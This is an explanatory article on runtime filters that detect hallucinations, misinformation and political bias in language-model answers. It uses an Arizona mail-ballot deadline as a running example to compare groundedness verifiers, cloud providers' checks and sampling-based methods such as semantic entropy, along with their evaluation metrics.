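# Detecting hallucinations, political bias and misinformation in model outputs with runtime filters

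## What is a runtime filter, and what is it meant to catch?

A runtime filter, which vendors often call a guardrail, is software that checks what a language model writes in live use and then passes, flags, changes or withholds it. Many guardrails screen for dangerous instructions or private data. A narrower group looks for hallucination (invented content), misinformation (false or misleading claims) and political bias (leaning towards one side of a dispute).

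Election questions are a good test of such filters because a wrong answer can keep someone from voting, and officials publish the right one. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that registration deadlines and mail-ballot procedures differ between states and localities and change with every election cycle. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the research nonprofit Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six leading models in June 2026 on voters' questions about ten US states. About 12% of the English answers were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% had the core fact right but left out something the voter needed. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes and lawsuits, so the national rate is probably lower. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises reporting by the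 US broadcaster NPR, describes a separate study of seven chatbots in October. It found outdated or inaccurate information in 13.9% of answers on voting logistics, and errors that could mislead a voter in 5.9%.

### Where a filter sits

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the user's question and the answer so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the answer and repeats until the answer ends. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes this as *y*ₜ ~ *p*(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎), where *x* is the question, *y*ₜ is the next token and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the answer so far. Nothing in this loop checks the answer against a document or the world, so a developer who wants that check has to add it.

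The simplest place to add a runtime filter is after the last token. The application holds the finished answer until the filter has read all of it, so the user has to wait. Most chatbots, however, show text as they generate it, so a filter has to judge incomplete answers. It can run after every token, which means several hundred checks for an answer of several hundred tokens, or after every sentence. SentGuard holds each sentence in a buffer and checks it while the model writes the next one, so the user reads one sentence behind the model. It screens for harmful content, and its scores don't show how well it would detect false claims, but the timing problem is the same for both. Yu and colleagues report that it caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones.

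Partial answers are harder to judge than complete ones. On its developers' own test set, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a guard model built to read complete responses, wrongly flagged 45.39% of safe answers at least once when it judged them sentence by sentence. A related model built to check text as it is generated wrongly flagged 12.59%. Factual claims are also hard to judge early because the end of a sentence can change the meaning of its beginning ("the deadline is Friday, unless you register in person"). *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) therefore targets entities such as names, which have clear boundaries. A detector can score these as soon as the model has written them, instead of waiting for the sentence to end, as it would for a whole claim.

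Developers also choose whether users can see streamed text before the filter has scanned it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both settings for Amazon's Bedrock service. By default, the filter scans each chunk of text before releasing it. In asynchronous mode, the user gets each chunk immediately while the scan runs in the background. The filter can then block only the text that follows a fault, so the user may already have read the fault itself, such as a wrong date.

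Software can also check logged answers afterwards. This is too late to help the person who got a bad answer, but it allows slower methods and can examine many answers together. Political bias is a systematic lean across answers, so it can only be seen this way. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI ran its bias test on a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of bias. OpenAI has also measured the share of incorrect claims in ChatGPT traffic after the fact.

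### What a filter can do

A filter's detector scores an output, and the filter acts when the score passes a threshold that the developer sets. *Token-Level Truth*, from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, describes a filter called HaluGate with a default threshold of 0.8 and four possible actions. It can only log the result. It can add a warning to the response's technical headers, which other software can use to show a disclaimer or send the answer to a human reviewer. It can also put the warning in the text itself, or block the answer and return an error.

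Other products try to repair the answer. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, the manual for a widely available filtering library, lists seven options, including sending the request back to the model with a note on which check failed, deleting sentences that look invented, dropping one bad field from structured data, and returning nothing. Only two of the seven work on a stream: logging the failure, and raising an exception, an error that the developer's code must handle. That limit makes sense, because a filter cannot repair a sentence the user has already read.

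A filter can also use the source documents to rewrite an answer. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a correction feature, still in preview, that replaces the parts of an answer that conflict with those documents. In Microsoft's example, a medical summary names the patient as Kevin, but the name in the record is Jane. The service returns the sentence with the name corrected.

### Four faulty answers about one deadline

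In 2026, if Arizona officials cannot verify the signature on a mail ballot, the voter has five calendar days after Election Day to fix the problem. An earlier version of the law allowed five business days, and in the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, every model except Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old rule. Election Day is November 3, so the deadline is November 8 under the current rule and would be November 10 under the old one, and a voter who trusted the wrong answer could turn up two days late.

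Suppose a chatbot receives the state's current page along with the question and still answers "November 10", contradicting the page. Giving a model documents to answer from is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and groundedness is the extent to which those documents support the answer. A lack of groundedness is the easiest fault to check for, because the filter has both texts and only needs to determine whether the claim follows from the passage, a relation called entailment.

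If the model has no source document and makes up a date, or a form that the voter must supposedly file, a groundedness detector has nothing to compare the answer with. According to vLLM, HaluGate cannot detect this kind of error and can at most label the answer as unverified. Other detectors measure how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens, check whether it gives the same answer when asked again, or examine its internal activations. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) explains that uncertainty measures fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time with high confidence, because the uncertainty score stays low. A superseded rule that once appeared on every official website is a likely source of such errors.

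Whether such an error counts as hallucination depends on the definition. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the input, and factuality as correctness against an established outside source. In its example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 gives Tokyo 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics. By December 2024 that answer was wrong, but it was not a hallucination because it was consistent with the training data. An Arizona deadline learned from the old statute would likewise be misinformation but not hallucination.

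If the document is a web page that still carries the old rule, a chatbot that repeats the rule accurately gives an answer that is fully grounded but false. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a *Washington Post* analysis of more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots, found frequent errors, often because the chatbots cited websites with incorrect information that also appeared to come from AI. To catch an error like this, a filter needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as the election office's records, and someone has to decide which outside sources to trust.

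A groundedness filter can make matters worse here. If the model answered "November 8" despite the stale page, the detector would flag a correct answer, and a correction feature that worked as designed would change it to the wrong date. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a simple example in which the supplied text lists 2001 as Google's founding year and the model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful to the source. Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date, which leaves whoever maintains the documents responsible for whether they are true.

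In the final case, the date is right and the page is current, but the user goes on to ask whether the shorter period is fair to voters. The chatbot sets out one party's case at length and leaves out the other's. Every sentence may be true and have a source, so checks on groundedness, uncertainty or facts would find nothing. OpenAI lists "asymmetric coverage" among the usual forms that bias takes in its models. To detect it, a filter needs a standard of neutrality that describes what a fair answer would have included, and people dispute that standard far more than they dispute a date. An omission alone is not enough to show political bias. Many of the incomplete answers that de la Fuente and colleagues recorded left out a deadline or an accepted form of identification, which hurts the voter without favouring a side.

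The terms used in this field can mislead anyone comparing products, because sources define them differently. Bang and colleagues call a contradiction of the supplied text an "intrinsic" hallucination and content that departs from the training data an "extrinsic" one. vLLM reverses the two terms. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures, so a score for "hallucination detection" means little unless the reader knows what the detector compared the answers with.

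### How to measure a detector

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers about voting rules and 12 are faulty, roughly the share of outdated and inaccurate answers in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test. A detector flags 20 of the 100. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Faulty answers | Sound answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Passed | 3 | 77 | 80 |
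| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of answers that are faulty before any filtering, here 12%. Recall is the share of faulty answers that the detector flags, here 9 of 12, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags, here 11 of 88, or 12.5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 9 of 20, or 45%. People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. This detector wrongly flags only one in eight sound answers, but more than half of its flags are wrong because sound answers far outnumber faulty ones. Precision falls further as faults become rarer.

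Accuracy, the share of all answers that the detector sorts correctly, is a poor guide to how well it works. The detector's accuracy here is 86%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 88%.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. If the developer raises it until the detector flags only 8 answers, 6 of them faulty, precision rises to 75% and recall falls to 50%. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number, twice their product divided by their sum. F1 is 0.56 at the original threshold and 0.60 at the higher one. A detector with a middling F1 can still make many errors. HaluGate's token detector, working alone, has an F1 of 59%, and vLLM reports that it misses nearly half of the hallucinations and that a third of its flags are wrong.

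The scores also depend on whether one counts answers or tokens. The table counts whole answers, while *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same formulas to single tokens, after using a threshold to turn graded scores into yes-or-no labels. In a fifty-token answer with one wrong date, perhaps two tokens are faulty, so token-level and answer-level F1 scores are not comparable even when both describe the same text.

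AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen faulty answer a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. The 12 faulty and 88 sound answers make 1,056 pairs; if the faulty answer has the higher score in 950 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Researchers like AUROC because they can compare detectors without choosing a threshold. But a filter in use must have a threshold, and the number of false alarms depends on it, so an operator cannot predict that number from the AUROC.

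A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often answers are actually faulty. If it gives each of a large group of answers an 80% chance of being faulty, about 80% of them should be. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the scores into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share that proved right, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, a bin with an average confidence of 0.92 and an actual accuracy of 0.75 has a gap of 0.17. If that bin held 20 of 100 answers, it would add 0.034 to the total. Calculating this error requires answers that someone has already checked, so it can show in advance that a system tends to be overconfident, but it cannot identify a particular mistake, such as a wrong deadline, in live use.

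## How does a filter check an answer against its source documents?

A groundedness filter compares the model's answer with the documents the application gave the model. It usually splits the answer into claims, pairs each claim with the retrieved passages, scores how well each passage supports the claim, and combines the scores into one verdict. Some filters merge these steps, but all of them test the answer only against the supplied text.

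### One answer, three claims

In an invented example about the Arizona signature deadline discussed earlier, the application retrieves two passages. Passage A reads, "If we cannot verify your signature, you have five calendar days after Election Day to confirm it. This year that is November 8." Passage B reads, "Voters at a polling place must show identification." The chatbot answers that voters can fix a signature problem after Election Day, that the deadline is November 10, and that they must bring photo identification.

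| Claim | Support from A | Support from B | Higher score | Verdict at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters can fix the problem after Election Day | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Supported |
| The deadline is November 10 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Unsupported |
| Voters must bring photo identification | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.31 | Unsupported |

These scores measure support, so the filter acts when a score falls below the threshold. For each claim, it keeps the higher of the two passages' scores because one good source is enough. Passage A contradicts the November 10 claim. Neither passage shows whether a voter needs identification to confirm a signature, but passage B covers a similar enough subject to raise that claim's score slightly.

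The filter must then combine the three results into one. A strict rule rejects the answer if any claim lacks support. An averaging rule gives 0.44 here, which also fails at a threshold of 0.5. The two rules can give different results on longer answers. If nine sentences score 0.97 and a tenth, with a wrong date, scores 0.04, the average is 0.88, so the averaging rule accepts the answer and the voter sees the wrong date.

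### Entailment verifiers

An entailment verifier is a model that takes one passage and one claim and estimates whether the claim follows from the passage. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes the steps of AlignScore, a method that Zha and colleagues published in 2023. AlignScore splits the answer into sentences and the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens, so that a small model can handle a source of any length. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score, and takes the mean. The result is (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *a*(*d*ⱼ, *c*ᵢ) for chunks *d*ⱼ and sentences *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, where *a* is the probability that the model assigns to the class "aligned".

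*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) judges each sentence separately and passes it if at least one document supports it with a score above 0.5. This assumes that a single document holds all the evidence for a sentence. If one web page gave the five-day rule and another gave the election date, a verifier would need both to confirm "November 8" and could reject this correct answer if it read them one at a time. The developer can avoid this by joining the documents before the check.

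Tang and colleagues found that earlier verifiers often overlooked part of a claim or failed to combine evidence from several sentences. In their example, a speaker in an interview transcript accepts that airlines can't control the weather but blames them for labor problems. A summary reports that experts dispute both excuses, although the speaker disputed only the one about labor. To teach a small model to notice such errors, the researchers had GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact in a claim, so that the fact followed only from the two together. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all the pairs and another with one sentence missing. The two documents are nearly identical, but only the complete one supports the claim.

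The researchers tested MiniCheck on ten datasets with human labels. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. The best MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7%, against 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. GPT-4 is an old model now, so the near-tie is out of date. MiniCheck's score is also modest, since its error rates on supported and unsupported claims average about 25%.

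Splitting an answer into smaller pieces makes it more expensive to check. Tang and colleagues cite a set of biographies of 110 to 150 words that contained 26 to 41 separate facts each, so checking every fact in one biography against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. When the researchers split sentences into single facts, GPT-4's score rose by 0.3 points and that of the best MiniCheck model fell by 1.4, while costs grew two- to fourfold. They advise against the extra step unless it clearly improves accuracy. Splitting can also show which part of a sentence lacks support.

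### RAGTruth, the shared test set

A detector that marks individual words needs training examples in which people have marked individual words. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides the dataset that most of the detectors in this section use for training or testing. It has 2,965 inputs for three tasks: answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, describing a restaurant or nightlife venue from structured data and reviews, and summarizing news. Six models responded to each input, for a total of 17,790 answers.

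Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field independently marked the faulty words in each answer, and a third review followed when they differed considerably. They agreed on 91.8% of whole answers and 78.8% of exact spans, so some of a detector's apparent errors in locating a fault may reflect disagreement between annotators. They labeled each fault as a conflict with the source or a baseless addition, and as evident or subtle. Even an evident conflict can be small, as in one answer about 3D ultrasounds. The source recommended having the scan between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and gave weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures, but the model gave weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures.

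Some labels depend on a policy choice. If a model added a true fact that the source did not contain, such as a local officer's name, the annotators marked it as a hallucination and attached a separate tag. They did the same when a model treated an empty data field as a "no", for example by writing that a restaurant has no outdoor seating. A developer who wants to allow such statements can use the tags to exclude them from the hallucination count.

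In RAGTruth, 43.1% of the answers contain at least one marked fault. The share is 29.1% for questions and 68.6% for venue descriptions. By model, it ranges from about 14% for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to 66% for Mistral-7B. All six models date from 2023, so a detector trained on RAGTruth learns from the mistakes of three-year-old models.

### Token-level classifiers

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) checks answers without a claim splitter or a pairing step. It joins the source, question and answer into one sequence and runs it through ModernBERT, an encoder, which processes a whole text at once and labels it instead of writing new text. The model gives each token in the answer a probability of being unsupported. Training counts only the errors on answer tokens, so the model learns to label the answer while using the source and question as context. In use, LettuceDetect flags tokens that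 score above 0.5 and merges neighbouring ones into spans. In the Arizona example, a perfect classifier would mark "November 10" and the words about photo identification.

The larger version has 396 million parameters and checks 30 to 60 answers a second on one GPU. On RAGTruth, it identified faulty answers with an F1 of 79.2%. A prompted GPT-4-turbo scored 63.4%, and RAG-HAT, a much larger fine-tuned model, scored 83.9%.

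LettuceDetect's overall score hides large differences between tasks. Its F1 was 88.5% on venue descriptions, 70.2% on questions and 59.7% on news summaries, where it missed 44% of the faulty answers. The 88.5% is less impressive than it looks, because faults are so common in the venue descriptions that flagging every description would already give an F1 of roughly 80%. Finding the exact faulty words is harder than flagging whole answers, and the F1 for that was 58.9% across all tasks.

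The 2026 successor, LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B (Kovács, He and colleagues, *Beyond Document Grounding*), is a generative model trained to copy out each unsupported string and label it as a contradiction, an unsupported addition or a fabricated reference. Ordinary software then finds the string in the answer. The model reads up to 32,768 tokens, eight times the original's limit. On the RAGTruth dataset, its F1 for classifying whole answers is 81.8%. Its F1 for locating the faulty words is 57.4%, no better than its predecessor's.

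The gains are in material that RAGTruth lacks, such as program code and the output of software tools. In one example, the detector should mark only the invented function name "set_active_device", not the correct code around it. On answers from coding assistants, the new detector's span F1 was 0.60, compared with 0.17 for the original. A 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck caught every faulty coding answer, but its precision was 50%. Half the answers in the test set were faulty, so flagging every answer would have produced the same result. According to Kovács and colleagues, most of these detectors treat correct new code as unsupported because it does not appear in the source.

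However, the comparison gives the new detector an advantage. A language model created both the detector's training examples and the coding test by inserting small errors into correct answers, so the detector was tested on the same kind of mistake it was trained on. Real coding errors may look different.

### Judges that give reasons

An LLM judge receives the source, the question and the answer in a prompt and writes a verdict. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) includes a typical prompt for a short explanation followed by a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The developer can use any model as the judge and change the criteria by editing the prompt.

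Patronus AI built the judge model Lynx for this one task by fine-tuning Llama 3 70B to read a question, a document and an answer, write out its reasoning, and end with "PASS" or "FAIL". The prompt requires the answer to add nothing to the document and contradict nothing in it, so the claim about photo identification fails even if it is true. Patronus AI's model card gives a limit of 8,000 tokens. It also lists RAGTruth among the training data, so a high RAGTruth score for Lynx is weak evidence of its accuracy. Patronus AI has since retired Lynx as a product, according to the company's *Research paper* page.

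A judge's reasons help a reviewer see what went wrong, but they don't make the verdict reliable. vLLM lists several known weaknesses of judges, including inconsistent verdicts on the same input and a bias toward longer answers regardless of accuracy. In Kovács and Recski's comparison, the prompted GPT-4-turbo caught 97.9% of the faulty RAGTruth answers, but fewer than half of its flags were correct.

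A judge can also check an answer one claim at a time. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, split answers into claims with a simple rule-based program and asked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model whether the source supported each one. They computed support as *P*(Yes) / (*P*(Yes) + *P*(No)), using the model's probabilities for those two words, and flagged claims below 0.5. One claim was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible prison term but not the arrest date, and the claim scored 0.00. Because the program had left both facts in one claim, the filter flagged the supported fact along with the unsupported one.

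The researchers compared these verdicts with RAGTruth's human marks on 6,921 claims, all from answers that another detector had already flagged. The judge caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but only 40% of its flags were correct. Its AUROC was 0.88, which many researchers would report as a good result. Changing the threshold helped only a little. At 0.10, precision rose to 46% and recall fell to 79%. Imperfect matching of claims to marked words may explain some of the apparent false alarms, but probably not most.

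Few studies compare the different designs directly, and the people who run them often have a stake in one of the detectors. Sardana compared five detectors on six datasets, and none was best on all six. A general model with a plain judging prompt was among the two best on financial documents, but Prometheus, a fine-tuned judge, did better on medical abstracts. Sardana could test Lynx on only two of the datasets because it had been trained on the other four. The Trustworthy Language Model, a commercial system that combines several signals, was at or near the top on every dataset, but Sardana's code is in a repository that belongs to Cleanlab, the company that makes the system. The study also counted every incorrect answer as a hallucination, which is a broader criterion than groundedness. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.86 for LettuceDetect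 and 0.66 for MiniCheck on the same 2,700 RAGTruth answers, but LettuceDetect had been trained on RAGTruth, and two of the three researchers created it.

### HaluGate, stage by stage

HaluGate, the vLLM project's filter, runs a token classifier and then an entailment verifier. It treats the results of software tools as the source documents. In vLLM's example, the model looks up the Eiffel Tower and receives the correct dates, 1887–1889, and height, 330 meters, but answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 meters tall.

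Before the model answers, the pipeline runs a small classifier called Sentinel, which estimates whether the user's question calls for facts. Requests for poems, opinions or help with code skip the remaining checks. vLLM reports 96.4% accuracy for this step on its validation data. The exemption saves a lot of computing, but it means the pipeline doesn't check coding answers for errors such as the invented functions and wrong version numbers in Kovács and colleagues' examples.

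If the question is factual and a tool has returned output, HaluGate collects that output, the question and the finished answer. A token classifier modelled on LettuceDetect then marks the words in the answer that the tool's output doesn't support, which in this example are "1950" and "500 meters". The default threshold is 0.8, higher than LettuceDetect's 0.5, so the classifier flags fewer words.

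An entailment model called Explainer then compares each marked span with the tool's output. If the output contradicts the span, HaluGate assigns a severity of 4. If the output neither supports nor contradicts it, the severity is 2. If the output supports the span, HaluGate treats the flag as a false alarm and drops it. Both Eiffel Tower errors are contradictions. The application receives the marked words, the number of contradictions and the highest severity. It can block contradictions and only label unverifiable claims.

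vLLM credits the token classifier with recall and the Explainer with precision. That is generous to a classifier that misses nearly half of all hallucinations when it runs alone. The Explainer examines only the spans that the classifier has marked, so it can remove false alarms but cannot recover a missed error. The full pipeline therefore misses at least as many. vLLM also tried to train a single classifier to find errors and name their type, and its F1 was only 21.7%. Kovács and colleagues' generative model does both jobs, with an F1 of 58.5% when the category also has to match, although on a different test set.

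### Checks from the cloud providers

Developers who don't want to run their own detector can rent one from any of the three largest cloud providers. AWS describes its service in *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, Microsoft in its guide to groundedness detection, and Google Cloud in *Check grounding with RAG*.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
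|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Source, question, answer | Source and answer, plus the question for question-answering tasks | Answer and up to 200 "facts" |
| Result | Scores for grounding and relevance | Grounded or ungrounded, with optional reasons | Support score, with citations |
| Main settings | Minimum scores from 0 to 0.99 | Medical or generic; summary or question answering | Citation threshold from 0 to 1, default 0.6 |
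| Stated limits | 100,000 characters of source, 1,000 of question, 5,000 of answer | Optimized for English | 4,096 tokens of answer |

Bedrock's relevance score catches answers that are faithful to the source but don't address the question, such as replying that London is the capital of the UK when the user asks for the capital of Japan. The grounding score catches answers that address the question but aren't supported by the source. In one of AWS's examples, the source lists 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments, but the model gives it as the card's transaction charge.

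The customer sets a minimum for each score, and Bedrock can block any answer that falls below it. AWS suggests starting at 0.7 for conversational uses, but only on Standard, the newer of the check's two versions. Classic, the older version and the default, lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and polite phrasing. The same answer can score differently on the two, so AWS tells customers to retest their thresholds if they switch. Tech Brew's *Amazon's new safeguards aim to cut down on AI fictions* (2024) reported Amazon's claim that the check removes up to 75% of hallucinations in summaries and RAG answers. That figure is a best case and does not show how many sound answers the check would block.

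Azure offers a fast mode that returns a yes-or-no result and a slower one that returns an explanation for each flagged segment. Microsoft recommends the fast mode for live applications and the slower one for development, so a live filter will usually return a result without an explanation.

Google's service looks for facts that support each claim in the answer and cites them. According to Google Cloud, a higher citation threshold produces fewer but stronger citations, and the overall support score rises with the share of claims that have support. As with averaging, a long answer with one wrong deadline can still score well. An application that needs every claim to be right should look at the results for individual claims.

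Bedrock also has a rule-based alternative, Automated Reasoning checks. The customer turns domain knowledge, such as a company's leave policy, into a set of formal rules, and Bedrock checks answers against those rules instead of a retrieved passage. According to AWS, the customer can write test cases first, and when a test fails, the console shows which rules produced the contradiction. One guardrail can use up to two such policies. AWS recommends the method for human resources policies, product information and operational workflows. It would suit the Arizona deadline well, because "five calendar days after Election Day" is easy to write as a rule, but it would be hard to write a rule for whether a chatbot gave a balanced account of the debate over that deadline.

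### When the document is wrong

All of these checks treat the source as correct, so an answer that faithfully repeats an out-of-date page passes. A better verifier would pass it more consistently, because a verifier receives only a passage and a claim, and it can't determine from these whether the passage is true. RAGTruth's labels train detectors to judge answers only against the source, since its annotators marked even true statements as faults when the source did not contain them.

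When Microsoft launched its correction feature, it cautioned that the feature aligns answers with the source documents but does not guarantee that the answers are accurate, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*. Formal rules have the same limit. If an administrator encodes an outdated deadline of five business days, Automated Reasoning checks will enforce it.

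## Does sampling a model several times expose invented answers?

When an application has no source document to check against, a filter can put the same question to the model several times and compare the answers. If the training data stated a fact often, the model should give much the same answer each time. If not, its probabilities spread over many possible next tokens and the answers should vary. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a tiny one. After "John Smith is a", no profession stands out, so sampling may pick any of them.

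### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales turned this idea into a detector that needs only the model's text. They had GPT-3 write one main answer and then 20 more at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. They then compared each sentence of the main answer with all 20 samples. In the most accurate of their five comparison methods, they asked a language model whether each sample supported the sentence, scored each yes as 0 and each no as 1, and averaged the scores. If 15 of the 20 samples fail to support a sentence about someone's birthplace, that sentence scores 0.75.

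The researchers tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators found something false in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Random guessing scores the share of sentences that are of the kind being sought, so it scored 73.0% at finding false sentences simply because they were so common. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4%, and the best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5%. At finding accurate sentences, which were much rarer, SelfCheckGPT scored 67.1% and guessing 27.0%.

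Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The correlation between the detector's scores for whole passages and the human scores rose from 0.78 to 0.86. A developer who has a reliable document should therefore check the model's answers against it first.

### Semantic entropy

Comparing samples word for word would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. They sample ten answers to a question. A language model then puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, given the question. Finally, they compute the entropy over the clusters:

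H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of cluster *c*. If the provider exposes token probabilities, p(c) comes from adding up the probabilities of the answers in the cluster. If the provider exposes only text, p(c) is the cluster's share of the samples. Farquhar and colleagues report that this "discrete" version performs about as well.

Suppose a chatbot answers the question about Arizona's signature deadline ten times. Six samples say November 8, three say November 10 and one says November 6. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats. Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30, and ten identical answers would give 0. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would flag this question even if the user was about to see the correct date, November 8, because entropy measures how much the answers disagree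 and not which answer is right.

Across 30 combinations of six models and five question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without clustering and 0.687 for a classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers. Semantic entropy needs no such training, and the classifier did worse when new questions differed from its training questions. But the models date from 2023, and the researchers withheld the passages that come with some of the question sets because the models otherwise made too few mistakes to study.

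The result depends heavily on how the answers are clustered. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave "1 October 1998" and others "1998". The clustering put these in separate groups, so the detector flagged a correct answer. "Five calendar days after Election Day" and "November 8" could cause the same problem. Pesaranghader and Li advise developers to test one fact per prompt and to calibrate the temperature, because too much randomness inflates the entropy and too little hides real inconsistency.

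Longer answers need extra steps, since two sampled biographies may differ only because they cover different parts of a life. For 21 biographies by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into 150 claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three times. For each question, the researchers computed the entropy over the new answers and the original claim, then averaged the results across each claim's questions. This worked better than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

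### Errors that repeat

If all ten samples give the same wrong date, November 10, the entropy is 0 and the filter passes the answer with the best possible score. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They aim to detect only "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and exclude errors that a model repeats because it learned them from training data. The value of sampling therefore depends on how many of a model's errors are arbitrary.

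Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, tested this on four models and three sets of factual questions: TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA. Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, write one token after another. The other two, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps. They sampled three answers per question and counted a hallucination when none of the three contained the correct answer. They called the error "Ghost" if at least two of the answers matched and "Flickering" if all three differed. LLaDA made a Ghost error when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, answering "baseball" three times instead of football. It made a Flickering error when asked who composed "The Mission", answering "various", "James Horner" and "The Doors" instead of Ennio Morricone.

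Disagreement between samples separated Flickering errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. For Ghost errors the AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55, which is at best about as good as guessing and sometimes much worse. The share of Ghost errors varied widely between models, and also with the rule for deciding whether two answers match.

| Model | Ghost share of errors, matching by shared words | Ghost share of errors, matching by mutual entailment |
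|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 65–77% | 20–44% |
| Dream 7B | 16–30% | 7–20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59–77% | 23–42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–67% | 37–56% |

Each range covers the three question sets. Semantic entropy uses mutual entailment, the stricter rule, so the right-hand column better shows what that method would miss. The scoring is also rough. For example, when Llama said three times that it could not determine a cathedral's religion, the rules counted this as a Ghost hallucination.

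A detector's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. On TriviaQA, 77.4% of LLaDA's errors were Ghosts, so the overall figure is 0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963, or 0.61. For Dream, 30.3% of errors were Ghosts, and the same calculation gives 0.77. The detector looks much better on Dream mainly because a smaller share of Dream's errors are the kind the detector misses.

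Darshan and colleagues warn that the raw gap in AUROC between the two kinds of error is partly circular, because they sorted the errors by agreement and then tested a detector that also measures agreement. The two agreement measures had a correlation of −0.94 to −1.00, so the detector was almost bound to fail on Ghosts. They then kept the groups fixed and tried two other measures, word overlap across the full responses and the distance between numerical representations of their meaning. The gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.13–0.29 on the first measure and 0.08–0.26 on the second, but it stayed positive for every model and question set.

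These two measures still use the same three samples that defined the groups. For a stricter test, the researchers took 18 samples from LLaDA for each of 150 questions, using nine to sort the errors into groups and the other nine to score the detector. The gap remained on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but nearly disappeared on PopQA, where it fell to 0.065 when comparing words and 0.019 when comparing meaning. Another test used only the order and confidence with which a diffusion model filled in a single answer. Ghosts were still harder to detect on all three question sets for LLaDA, though the difference for Dream was statistically significant on only one. The AUROC for Ghosts rose to between 0.60 and 0.79, so information from inside the model can expose some errors that sampling misses.

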